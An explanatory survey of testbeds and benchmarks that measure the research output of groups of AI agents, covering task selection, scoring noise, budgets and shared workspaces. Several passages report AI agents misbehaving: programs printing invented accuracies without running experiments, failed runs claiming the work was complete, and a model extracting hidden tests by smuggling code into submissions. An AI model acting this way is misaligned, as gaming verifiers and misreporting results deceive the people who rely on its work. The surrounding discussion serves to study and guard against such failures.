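# Testbeds for measuring the research output of large groups of AI agents

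## What these testbeds measure and why role-play is not enough

A testbed for the research output of AI agents is an experiment that gives a group of agents a research problem and scores what the group submits. It measures how much more a large group achieves than a single agent, or than the same number of agents working alone, on the same budget. Language-model systems have written complete research papers since 2024, and by 2026 some developers were running thousands of agents at once.

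### Agents, teams and verifiers

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which generates the next step. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a test that changes the model and the harness at once cannot separate their effects.

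A collective is any set of agents working on the same research problem, whether or not they communicate. A team is a collective whose members can exchange messages or share files.

The verifier is the program that scores a submission. If the task is to speed up a program, the verifier times the new version and checks that its answers are still right. If the task is to train a better language model, it measures the model's loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text. For a mathematical proof, the verifier can be a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step. A ground-truth task is one that a verifier can score by running, measuring or proving something, regardless of how well the write-up reads.

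### Role-play and ground truth

In a role-play simulation, the experimenter tells agents to act as scientists and studies how they behave. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia?*, simulated more than 40,000 researchers at 8,000 institutions. The simulated researchers choose topics, submit papers, review one another, apply for grants and drop out when their money is gone, but they do no research. When one needs a paper to submit, the software retrieves real papers from an archive and the agent picks one. Jin and colleagues chose this design so that errors in machine-written papers would not obscure the dynamics they wanted to study, which is sensible for their questions. They found, among other things, that resubmission of rejected papers raises the load on each active reviewer from about two reviews to 6.64. But because every paper in the simulation already exists, it gives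 no estimate of how many new results 40,000 agents would produce.

*ResearchTown* (2024), an earlier simulated community, came a little closer to scoring output. Its benchmark hides a real paper, has the agents write the missing text, and measures how similar their version is to the original. This rewards agents for reproducing what human scientists have already published. The benchmark can't score a new result, because there would be no original paper to compare it with.

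In a ground-truth test, the agents have to lower a measured loss, speed up a program or write a proof that a checker accepts. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of running long research jobs, all using GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex coding agent. When the task was to speed up a kernel, the small inner routine of a program, the paper's method reached the strongest rival's average final result with 14.5 times fewer tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. On four tasks from the FrontierSWE benchmark, the method trailed the best rival after 175 million tokens but led after 700 million. It is hard to see how anyone could have learned from reading the agents' conversations that the ranking depended on the token budget.

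Giving agents job titles does not in itself turn a test into role-play. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a "city" of about ten thousand agents, with principal investigators, sceptics and grant panels. One of its labs still reported a result that a computer can check. The lab grew a language model from a smaller trained one, and it reached 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than the same model trained from scratch. The labs that tested this claim do not yet agree about it, but further runs can settle the disagreement because it is about a measurement.

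An invented example shows what can go wrong without a testbed that measures results. Suppose a company has a training script that takes 60 minutes to bring a small model to a set loss, and it asks twelve agents to shorten the time. One agent plays the director, another the statistician, and two more the reviewers. They meet every morning, post 900 messages, argue over rival designs and write a clear paper reporting a 22% saving from a new data cache. Both reviewers accept it. When the company runs the submitted script, it takes 61 minutes. A mistake near the top of the file keeps the cache from switching on, and the 22% came from comparing a run on an idle machine with a run on a busy one. A thirteenth agent, working alone with no assigned role, changes how the script loads its data, writes two lines about the change, and brings the time down to 51 minutes.

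The logs are poor evidence of research, though anyone who judged by them would have picked the twelve. Developers train language models to produce fluent text, and a harness that prompts agents to hold meetings will get meetings whether or not the agents have anything to discuss. That training also made the paper plausible, and its reviewers read the text without running the script. The 900 posts on the message board show only how much the agents posted.

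Real logs can mislead in the same way. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a 2026 benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best configurations finished 20. The benchmark's builders found that in one harness, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Gusev and Bernal Neira also had groups of agents work on whole topics with no fixed problem and no scorer. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and formal proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira expect a review would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so the rest may well be valuable, but its volume is not a measure of research until somebody checks it.

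### What a thousand more copies add

Once one agent can do useful research, its developer can start a thousand more by paying for the computing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The testbeds are meant to measure how much more research thousands of copies get done than one copy does, or than the same thousands do with no contact between them.

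Research output is not guaranteed to grow in proportion to the number of agents. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work have only one result between them, because a second copy of a known idea is mostly worthless.

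Forecasters write this into their models as a parallelisation penalty, λ, which is at most 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) the number of AI researchers that a firm can run is

A × K / c

where A is the quality of its algorithms, K the computing power it sets aside for running models, and c the computing power that one copy needs. Better algorithms allow more copies, and more copies may find better algorithms; an "intelligence explosion" is that loop running away. How fast it turns depends in part on λ. In the usual form of these models, research effort counts only after the modeller has raised it to the power λ. If λ is 1, a thousand times the effort yields a thousand times the progress, other things being equal. At λ = ¾ it yields about 178 times, and at λ = ½ about 32. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses ¾ in an estimate that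 ends with more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress in a decade. A different λ would change that figure a good deal.

λ may not even be a constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a growing population of AI researchers that takes the easily divided tasks first. Each newcomer then finds less to do in parallel, until almost nothing is left but to wait for experiments that have to run one after another. If research is like that, a test with ten agents is a poor guide to ten thousand. Trammell calls the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work a missing parameter in models of technological development. A testbed that holds the budget fixed while it varies the number of agents and their organisation is a direct way to estimate it, at least for problems small enough to test on.

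### The automated laboratories of 2024 and 2025

Three early systems show how researchers first measured the work of research agents. They ran on models that developers have long since replaced, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, so their scores don't show what agents can do now. The gaps in their designs still matter, because testers could repeat all of them even with better models.

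*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that goes from idea to finished paper. A human supplies a small working training script. The system proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, edits the script, runs up to five rounds of experiments and writes the paper, all for less than $15. An automated reviewer, GPT-4o working from a conference's reviewing guidelines, then scores the paper, and this score is the measure of success. On 500 conference submissions, the reviewer did about as well as human reviewers overall (65% balanced accuracy against 66%), but it accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for humans.

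One paper that Lu and colleagues examined closely described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better. They also conceded that the system ran too few experiments to compare new methods with their baselines at equal parameter counts, computation or running time. They suspected that one of the papers they highlighted reported a gain only because its method made the model bigger.

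Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, used a later version to produce three papers, filtering the output by hand at each stage, and submitted them to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. Human referees scored one of the three above the acceptance threshold. The article also includes a curve showing that the automated reviewer gives higher scores to papers produced with more computing. A tester would want to know whether the quality of the papers also rises, which the curve doesn't establish.

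*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) divides a similar pipeline among agents with job titles. A PhD student and a postdoc plan the experiments, engineers write the code, and a professor helps with the report. Ten human PhD students scored 15 of the resulting papers and gave them 3.8 out of 10 on average, while the automated reviewers gave them 6.1. Accepted papers at the conference in question average about 5.9. The automated reviewers also ranked the papers from GPT-4o first and those from o1-preview last, and the humans did the opposite. That may be chance, since there were only five papers per model and the scores differed by a few tenths of a point, but a tester who chose a model by the automated score would have picked the one the humans ranked last.

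Schmidgall and colleagues ran one ground-truth test, on ten machine-learning competitions from the benchmark MLE-bench. Their coding module won four medals, and the best of the three rival programs won two. Two of the rivals ran on GPT-4o and the other on o1-preview, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the model. The coding module also competed alone, so the test doesn't show whether discussion among the student, postdoc and professor agents improved anything.

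*AgentRxiv* comes closest of the three to a testbed for groups. It connects whole Agent Laboratory pipelines to a shared archive, where each laboratory can search the others' reports (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025). The laboratories had to find better prompting and reasoning methods to raise the share of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 set that a small model, GPT-4o mini, answers correctly. The model began at 70.2%. One laboratory raised this to 78.2% over 40 papers when it could read its own earlier reports, but stalled at 73.8% when it could not. Three laboratories that read each other's work reached 79.8%.

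The runs with and without old reports followed the same procedure, and comparing them suggests that memory helps. The evidence for collaboration is weaker. The three laboratories scored 1.6 points higher than the single one, or eight problems out of 500, but they wrote 120 papers instead of 40 and spent $279.60 instead of $92. Schmidgall and Moor also picked the winning methods by their scores on those same 500 problems, so three laboratories had three times as many chances of a lucky high score. Comparing averages is fairer than comparing the best of three laboratories with a single one. The sharing laboratories averaged 78.7%, and three more single-laboratory runs averaged 77.4%, a gap of 1.3 points.

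The single laboratory's best method has the model reason along several paths before it answers, so it uses more computation per question than the baseline it beat. It also raised GPT-4o mini's scores on three other sets of questions, so luck on MATH-500 doesn't fully explain the improvement. Some of the programs the agents wrote printed invented accuracies, in some cases from random numbers without running any experiment. Schmidgall and Moor caught these by having people check the code and output behind each figure before reporting it, which is feasible for 120 papers but would not be for 100,000.

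### Five decisions for a tester

Whoever builds such a test has to settle five things, preferably before the first agent starts.

1. The task: a problem with room for improvement, whose result a program can score on material that the agents could not tune against.
2. The set-up, meaning the model and harness, the number of agents, what each can read of the others' work, and whether one of them directs the rest.
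3. The budget. Two groups need the same allowance of some named resource, such as tokens, dollars or hours. Forty papers for each laboratory is not the same budget when one side has three laboratories.
4. The control condition, which is whatever the group has to beat. One agent with the whole budget is a candidate; so are equally many agents with no contact, of which the tester keeps the best result (best-of-N). Asaria and colleagues, for all their ten thousand agents, had not yet compared their city with any other arrangement at matched compute when they wrote in October 2026, so how much its institutions add is unknown.
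5. Verification: how the tester confirms that the score came from the work the group submitted, and that the program behind it did not simply print a good number.

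## Choosing research tasks that can be scored

Most benchmarks of AI research are designed for one agent at a time. A large group makes many more attempts at a task. Each attempt may produce a real improvement, but it may also score well through measurement noise, by recalling a known answer or by exploiting a flaw in the verifier. A task that ranks single models well enough may therefore be useless for comparing groups.

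### What a usable task needs

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, lists eight criteria for choosing an optimisation problem to compare agents with people. These criteria also cover most of what a test of groups needs, but none concerns how well several agents can work on the problem at once.

The task needs an automatic score, preferably a single number. If one group's script is faster and another's uses less memory, both can claim to have won unless the tester decided beforehand how to weigh speed against memory. Where no program can score the work, testers often use a language model as the judge, but there is evidence against relying on one. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used seven tasks from machine-learning competitions, each with a metric its organisers had chosen. OpenAI's o1 model also rated the agents' solutions from 1 to 5 on several qualities,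 including innovativeness. The innovativeness ratings had almost no correlation with measured effectiveness (−0.06).

This doesn't show that o1 misjudged novelty, since an idea can be new and still fail. The solutions were also mostly poor, so there was little success for any rating to track. In 2025, the best agent, using a model that Google has long since replaced, closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. But a tester who had ranked groups by novelty ratings would have learned almost nothing about whose methods worked. Solutions that scored below the baseline often got favourable ratings, which is the pattern to look for wherever a judge's rating replaces a measurement.

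A scoring program can also score work incorrectly if agents find a way around it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions.

The tasks also need to leave room for scores above current results. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had completed nearly all the tasks, leaving too few very long ones for a precise estimate.

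Scores also bunch together when tasks leave little headroom. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the 36 optimisation tasks in AutoLab, which are scored from 0 to 1. The best and worst models' averages differed by 0.150 on the puzzles, where every model did well, and by 0.403 on the tasks in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors (GPUs). A team and an independent arm might well tie on the puzzles, and the tie would not show whether teamwork helps.

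A task that is too hard has the same effect at the bottom of the scale. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) found that an agent running on GPT-5 beat the baseline in one of 15 runs. In a comparison of two kinds of team at that success rate, nearly every run on both sides would fail.

Scores must also vary little enough from run to run for a difference to be visible. Part of the variation is measurement noise, because the same script takes a slightly different time each time it runs. A proof checker has no such noise, since it always gives the same verdict on the same proof. METR ran into this problem in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Runs with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but METR found no improvement when it timed their final scripts again. The agents had been keeping whichever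 changes got a lucky timing.

Timing noise is more likely to pass for progress when more agents submit changes. Suppose that repeated timings of one script vary with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and that the errors follow a bell curve. If every change is worthless, the best of ten will still look about 0.8% faster than the original, the best of 100 about 1.3%, and the best of 1,000 about 1.6%. METR estimates that a real 1% gain in the speedrun takes roughly $2,500 of human labour, so 1,000 agents could seem to have produced a valuable result when they had improved nothing. A gain that shrinks or disappears when the script is timed again is a sign of this error.

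The rest of the variation lies in the work itself, because the same agents with the same instructions produce a better method on one occasion than on another. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs that each condition needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference to detect. If scores vary by 0.10 and the tester wants to see a gain of 0.05, each condition needs about 64 runs, and in a test of groups one run is the work of an entire group. With three runs per condition on a single task, only differences well above two standard deviations are likely to show. Averaging over many tasks helps a good deal, which is an argument for a set like AutoLab over one favourite problem.

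Trials have to be cheap. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR let the agents hold four large GPU machines continuously. When trials are expensive, error bars are wide and the tester can afford to run some conditions only once. In a large group, if the number of finished experiments stops rising as the tester adds agents, the added agents are waiting for a free GPU, and the test is measuring the limit on GPUs.

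A group also needs a task that can be improved in several independent ways. The NanoGPT speedrun seems to be one. The Decoder reports that 82 documented steps have cut its training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. A tester can check whether improvements are independent by merging what different agents found. If ten agents each cut a script's running time by 1% with unrelated changes, the merged script should take about 90% of the original time. If it still takes 99%, the agents have probably all found the same improvement.

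Variety in the logs is weaker evidence than a successful merge. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that search for improvements to machine-learning code, and found no significant link between the number of distinct solution types a program tried and its final score. A simple program that keeps each improvement and discards everything else tends to do best where small changes often help, while programs that keep several lines of work open tend to do better where most changes fail. Presumably, a large group has most to offer on problems where improvements are rare, though *FML-bench* did not test groups.

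Finally, the answers should not already be published. On six of the seven MLRC-Bench tasks, GPT-4o closed at most about a tenth of the gap to the top human entry. On the seventh, rainfall prediction, it closed 47.5%, and Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues suspect the reason is that similar solutions are easy to find online. Typical signs of a leaked answer are one score far above the others and a large jump in score before the agent has run any experiments. In a team, a leak can also look like cooperation if one agent recalls the published method and posts it for the others to build on.

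METR adds that the agent's developer should not have trained it on the problem, and that earlier agents should not already have made the improvements that agents find easily. These conditions are hard to meet at once, because a recent starting point may include other agents' work, and if the starting point is old, the model's training data may describe the improvements that followed.

### The main families of tasks

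MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The agent trains models on the competition's data and submits a file of predictions, which the verifier scores with the competition's own metric and compares with the human leaderboard. The scoring is clear and the problems are varied, but many of the competitions are old, and Garikaparthi and colleagues count the benchmark among those whose solutions models may have seen in training. MLE-bench also mostly rewards good engineering, so it may be enough to test whether a team builds things faster, but it is weak evidence about research.

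In a second family, agents improve the training of a small language model. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, is about the simplest form of it. An agent edits the training code, runs it briefly, keeps the change if the score improves, and starts again. The score is validation bits per byte: the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. One computes it as

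bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

with the loss in natural-logarithm units. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes matters because an agent may change how the model splits text into tokens. Loss per token would then shift even if the model predicted the text no better, whereas the number of bytes stays the same.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, the submission is a training script and the score is its running time. METR tested agents on it in July 2026, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds that people had already worked hard to reach. It measured what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR's estimates for the models it tried ranged from $0 to $3,000. At METR's price for human work, $3,000 buys a speed-up of about 1.2%, so the agents were good value only for very small gains.

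In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the agents improve only the optimiser, the rule by which training adjusts the model's weights. Lower scores are better, with a baseline of 3,290 and a human record of 2,600. The best of 153 runs, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 after 8.7 days and 811 experiments, which closes 81.7% of the gap. This is compatible with METR's much less impressive result, because Prime Intellect's agents started well short of the human record and METR's started almost at it. A tester who wants to see large differences between groups should probably start them some way back from the record, although part of what the groups find will then be rediscovery.

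The ranking of the models also depended on when they were compared. After 24 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 3,120 to 3,180. Sonnet 5's final record was 3,105 after two days, and Opus 4.8's was 3,018 after three. METR has made a constrained version for its own tests, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and METR (2026) used it as one of five tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

AutoLab has a wider range of tasks, with seven in model development, 15 in system optimisation, ten puzzles and four in CUDA. The agent starts with a working but deliberately poor solution and has between two and 12 hours to improve it. The verifier scores the result from 0 to 1, using the starting version and an expert's solution as reference points. Li and colleagues ran each of seven models three times on every task, for a total of 756 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, at 0.739.

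The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on average, but only 0.122 apart when comparing each model's best of three runs. Weaker models could often find a good solution, but did so less reliably. This matters for tests of groups, because repetition alone closed nearly half of the gap without any cooperation between agents. Li and colleagues also had language models look for new methods among the 252 best solutions (one for each model and task), and only three qualified. The exact count deserves some caution because such ratings had little relation to effectiveness in MLRC-Bench, but it fits the paper's description of the agents as engineering optimisers.

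FML-bench is the best of these for comparing ways of organising the work, because it holds so much else constant. In each of its 18 tasks, the agent gets a published codebase, a list of files it may edit, and 100 steps to improve on the baseline. Each step is one run of the validation command, which must finish within 40 minutes on a single GPU. All agents use the same code editor. The framework picks the version that did best in validation and scores it once on a held-out test, so an agent's score doesn't depend on which version it would have chosen to submit.

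Zou and colleagues ran six agent strategies three times on each task, for a total of 324 runs, all using GPT-5.4. The most elaborate strategy, a four-stage tree search, scored 0.193, and the simplest, autoresearch, scored 0.192. Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent that starts out like autoresearch and branches out when progress stalls, and it scored higher than both. They designed it after seeing the other results, so it still needs testing on new tasks. The ranking also may not hold for other models.

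ResearchGym comes closest to ordinary research. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers from 2025 conferences, filtered them down to 90 and chose five by hand. From each paper's code they removed the new method and left the data, the baselines and the evaluation script. The agent has to invent a method that beats the baselines on the paper's metrics. The five papers are divided into 39 sub-tasks. To check that the prepared tasks worked, the researchers put the missing method back and confirmed that it reproduced the original scores, a precaution worth copying. The GPT-5 agent beat the baseline in only one run, in which it also beat the paper's own method. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. These results date from February 2026 and the model is now old, so they are a poor guide to how hard the tasks are for current agents.

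These benchmarks use different methods to put results on a common scale, and the choice of method can change how a result looks. For example, on a hypothetical task, the baseline might get 80% of answers right, the best human method 84%, and an agent 82%.

| Scoring rule | Baseline | Agent | Human method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLRC-Bench: share of the gap between baseline and human method closed | 0% | 50% | 100% |
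| ResearchGym: agent's score divided by the human method's score | 0.952 | 0.976 | 1 |
| FML-bench: gain over the baseline divided by the full range of the metric | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The same two percentage points look like half the job, nearly all of it or almost none, depending on the scoring rule. Under ResearchGym's rule, an agent that submits the baseline unchanged already scores 0.952. FML-bench also counts anything below the baseline as zero, which hides how badly a failed run went. The share of the gap is probably the easiest score to read when comparing groups, provided the gap is wide compared with the noise.

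### Research questions without a metric

In all these tasks, somebody else has already decided what to measure. Researchers often have to work out what evidence would settle a question, or notice that their whole approach has failed. An agent can do well on AutoLab without having to do either. Such work is traditionally assessed by peer review, which is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

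In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used better-informed judges. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in model credits, GPU time and full access to the web.

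The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but then tested them on small hand-made or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credits unused. When AI reviewers pointed out problems in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in nearly all the same ways.

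A benchmark with a fixed metric would have missed most of this. But the evidence covers only two questions, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both limits and argue that the papers were too bad for bias to matter, which is plausible at grades of 1 and 2. Bias would matter if the graders had to choose between a team's decent paper and a slightly better one from the independent arm. Each grade also takes an expert days, so it would be infeasible to grade the 64 runs per condition in the earlier example, or to grade a thousand independent papers to find the best.

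A sensible compromise is to compare groups on tasks that a program can score, repeated as many times as the budget allows, and then have experts grade the groups' work on a few open-ended questions. The scored tasks can show that one arrangement of agents outperforms another. Experts can then judge whether the better group also does well at the parts of research that the score leaves out, though two or three expert grades are too few to determine which group is better.

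### How quickly models outgrow a task set

Whatever tasks the tester picks will not stay hard for long. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of time-horizon tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. By March, Cotra was describing the set as nearly saturated. METR added much longer tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

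At that rate, a set whose longest tasks are eight times as long as those models can now do lasts three doublings, or about a year. This estimate is rough because it depends on rough measurements of how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the doubling time stable under every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress. A strong group may also exhaust a task sooner than the single agents these estimates are based on.

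Expert solutions become outdated as a standard for scoring in the same way. In December, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the experts on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, with hidden tests and up to 12 hours for each. If a verifier gave full marks for matching the expert on tasks like these, most teams of such agents would tie for the top score. Problems with no maximum score, such as the speedrun, stay useful for longer, but their starting points still need replacing as agents contribute to the record and new models learn from it.

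METR's other response was to add tasks that call for judgment. In one, Newsroom America reports, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, but scoring the first depends on the opinion of METR's staff, and a tester with hundreds of submissions to compare would soon run out of staff to judge them. For measuring groups, it is probably better to keep finding new problems that a program can score, even if each stays useful for only a year.

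## Setting up the agents: workspaces, messages and roles

A single agent can work in one folder on one machine, but ten agents sharing a folder will overwrite each other's files, and soon nobody can tell which change produced which score. A testbed for groups therefore needs infrastructure that a single agent doesn't. The builder must also decide what each agent may read and who chooses the experiments, because those choices affect whether the agents try different ideas or repeat the same one.

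### The parts of a shared workspace

Each agent first needs its own sandbox, an environment with a private copy of the files where it can edit and run code without affecting other agents' work. If two agents share a training script, one might double the batch size just before the other lowers the learning rate and starts a run. The second agent would then attribute the result to the learning rate, even though the run used both changes. Sandboxes have to separate the hardware as well as the files, because two timing runs on the same GPU slow each other down.

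The agents then need a shared record of what each experiment changed and how it scored. Failures are the most useful entries, because the best script already contains the changes that worked but doesn't show which ones failed. Without the record, a tenth agent could repeat an experiment that nine others have found useless. A queue of planned experiments, which agents claim one at a time, keeps them from duplicating experiments that are still running.

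Most builders use Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, to keep the exact script behind every score. Otherwise, an agent may report a result from a script that it has since edited, and neither the tester nor the other agents can reproduce the result.

Agents use the message channel for whatever doesn't fit in a table of results, such as the likely reason for a failure or an objection to somebody's plan. It prevents one agent from spending hours on a problem that another has already solved. The independent arm has to run without the channel, so the tester should be able to switch it off without changing anything else. That arm also has to run without the shared record, because agents that can read each other's results are still working as a team, even if they never exchange messages.

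The scoring service runs outside the sandboxes so that agents can't read the test answers or edit the verifier. It accepts a submission and should return as little as possible beyond a score, because an agent can use detailed feedback to work out the hidden tests, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, the harness should log every command, output and message in storage that the agents cannot write to. The shared record cannot serve this purpose because the agents write its entries and may get them wrong. With a separate log, the tester does not have to rely on an agent's claim that its work is complete.

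### One agent, parallel workers and a relay of experts

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of organising agents, using a small testbed with several of these parts. The task was Karpathy's autoresearch, adapted to an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The agents edited a training script to lower a small model's validation bits per byte. Training was limited to 300 seconds in one set of runs and 600 in another.

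Every candidate script had its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of the code that draws on the same stored history. For each change, agents had to submit a reason, a short summary, and pairs of text blocks giving the lines to find and their replacements; they could not rewrite the whole script. A preflight check caught syntax errors before they could waste a training run. All three arrangements also kept a shared file of what had improved the score and what had crashed, so differences between them should not come from one having a memory that another lacked.

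In the simplest arrangement, one agent ran the autoresearch loop alone. In the second, several workers proposed and tested changes in parallel. If more than one found an improvement in the same round, a coordinator merged the changes, tested the merged script and kept it only if it scored better than the best script from a single worker. In the third, three expert agents, on architecture, optimisation and efficiency, edited one script in sequence over six turns, passing on short summaries of their changes. Training began only after the last turn. If the script crashed, an engineer agent tried to repair it.

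With 300-second runs, the parallel workers made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the relay made three. The workers' improvements were narrow. Over many rounds, they kept reducing the expansion ratio of the network's feed-forward layers, from 4 to 0.75. The relay's patches were more varied, and one changed the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and an embedding setting together.

Shen and colleagues conclude that parallel workers suit broad, shallow searches under a short time limit, while expert teams suit deeper redesigns with more time. The comparison is too loose to establish either point. In each round the parallel workers trained several candidates and the expert team trained only one, so the workers had more chances to improve the score. The loop accepted any drop in the loss without a second run to rule out noise, and the researchers report no repeats of the whole experiment.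 The evidence for expert teams is mostly the variety of their patches, but a complicated patch is useful only if it scores better than a simple one.

The testbed's way of counting failures is worth copying because the final score alone would not distinguish a team that loses because its scripts crash from one that has run out of ideas. It sorts each proposal into one of four outcomes: wrong format, failure in the preflight check, crash during training, or a completed run. Shen and colleagues report the share of each outcome, like the final scores, only in charts. The parallel workers had the lowest rates of preflight failures and crashes, and the single agent failed often. The relay was fragile because each expert saw the others' edits and summaries but not their reasoning, and three sensible edits can still produce a network whose layers don't fit together.

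### AutoScientists, a crew without a manager

Shen and colleagues chose a fixed relay because free conversation could make crashes much more frequent. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) gives its agents more freedom. The standard team has three analysts that propose experiments and six agents that run them. All nine use Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simple program starts the agents in rotation, and each one reads the shared state, does one piece of work, records it and stops.

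The agents start without teams. They post research directions on a forum, criticise each other's posts, and vote on whether to continue the discussion. Once a majority has voted to stop, the analyst whose name comes last alphabetically writes the list of teams. This rule gives one agent the job without putting it in charge. In a run on language-model training, the agents formed teams for architecture, training schedule and optimiser. If a team's recent experiments have not made progress, an analyst can reopen the discussion, and the agents may then merge, split or close teams.

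Agents also criticise proposals before any of them run, so a duplicate or known dead end wastes only tokens. An analyst must submit two proposals at a time, in different directions, and at least one must be bold (for example, changing the number of parameters by 10% or more). An analyst with no bold idea must explain why on the forum. Proposals then go into a queue that has a version number. The system rejects changes from any agent that read an older version, so two agents can't claim the same experiment.

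Every agent builds on the current best script, so a single lucky score can mislead the whole crew. AutoScientists compares the apparent improvement, Δ, with σ, the standard deviation between runs of the same code:

- If Δ is more than 2σ, the new script becomes the best.
- If Δ is between 0 and 2σ, the agent runs it again with a different random seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the old best.
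- Otherwise the agent rejects it.

The system estimates σ from the repeat runs that this rule produces. If n scripts have each run twice, with scores a and b, then

σ = √( Σ(a − b)² / 2n )

This rule is sensible for about 100 experiments. If the noise is normally distributed and the old script's score is accurate, about 2.3% of worthless changes would still pass the 2σ threshold on their first run. A group that tries 1,000 changes should probably rerun every apparent winner.

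Gao and colleagues compared the crew with a single autoresearch agent at five minutes of training per experiment. The crew reached about 0.978 bits per byte after 34 experiments, and the single agent after 65. But after 50 experiments the scores were 0.9777 and 0.9790, a gap slightly smaller than the 0.0015 that the researchers' noise threshold implies. A second comparison gives better evidence. Both sides started from a script that the crew had already improved and had the same list of dead ends. The crew accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, one of them a recalibration of the starting score, and reached 0.9730, while the single agent accepted none in 100. The crew used more tokens for a similar number of experiments.

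The researchers also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. On the language-model task, where lower scores are better, teams fixed in advance scored 0.9833, and teams that the agents formed themselves but could not change later scored 0.9806. A run that kept the full system's original teams throughout scored 0.9794. Gao and colleagues read the gap between this and the full system's 0.9777 as consistent with a benefit from reorganising during the run. But three runs of the full system scored 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, so one did slightly worse than the run that kept the original teams. The evidence that good initial teams help is stronger than the evidence that reorganising them does.

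The effect of cutting off all contact between agents varied widely by task. On a task about communication between cells, isolated agents scored 0.435 and the full crew scored 0.924. On hERG, a drug-safety task, isolated agents scored 0.853, close to the full crew's 0.867 and higher than every version of the crew with only one part missing. Outscoring those versions would be odd if each part helped by itself, but with only one run per condition, noise is the likelier explanation.

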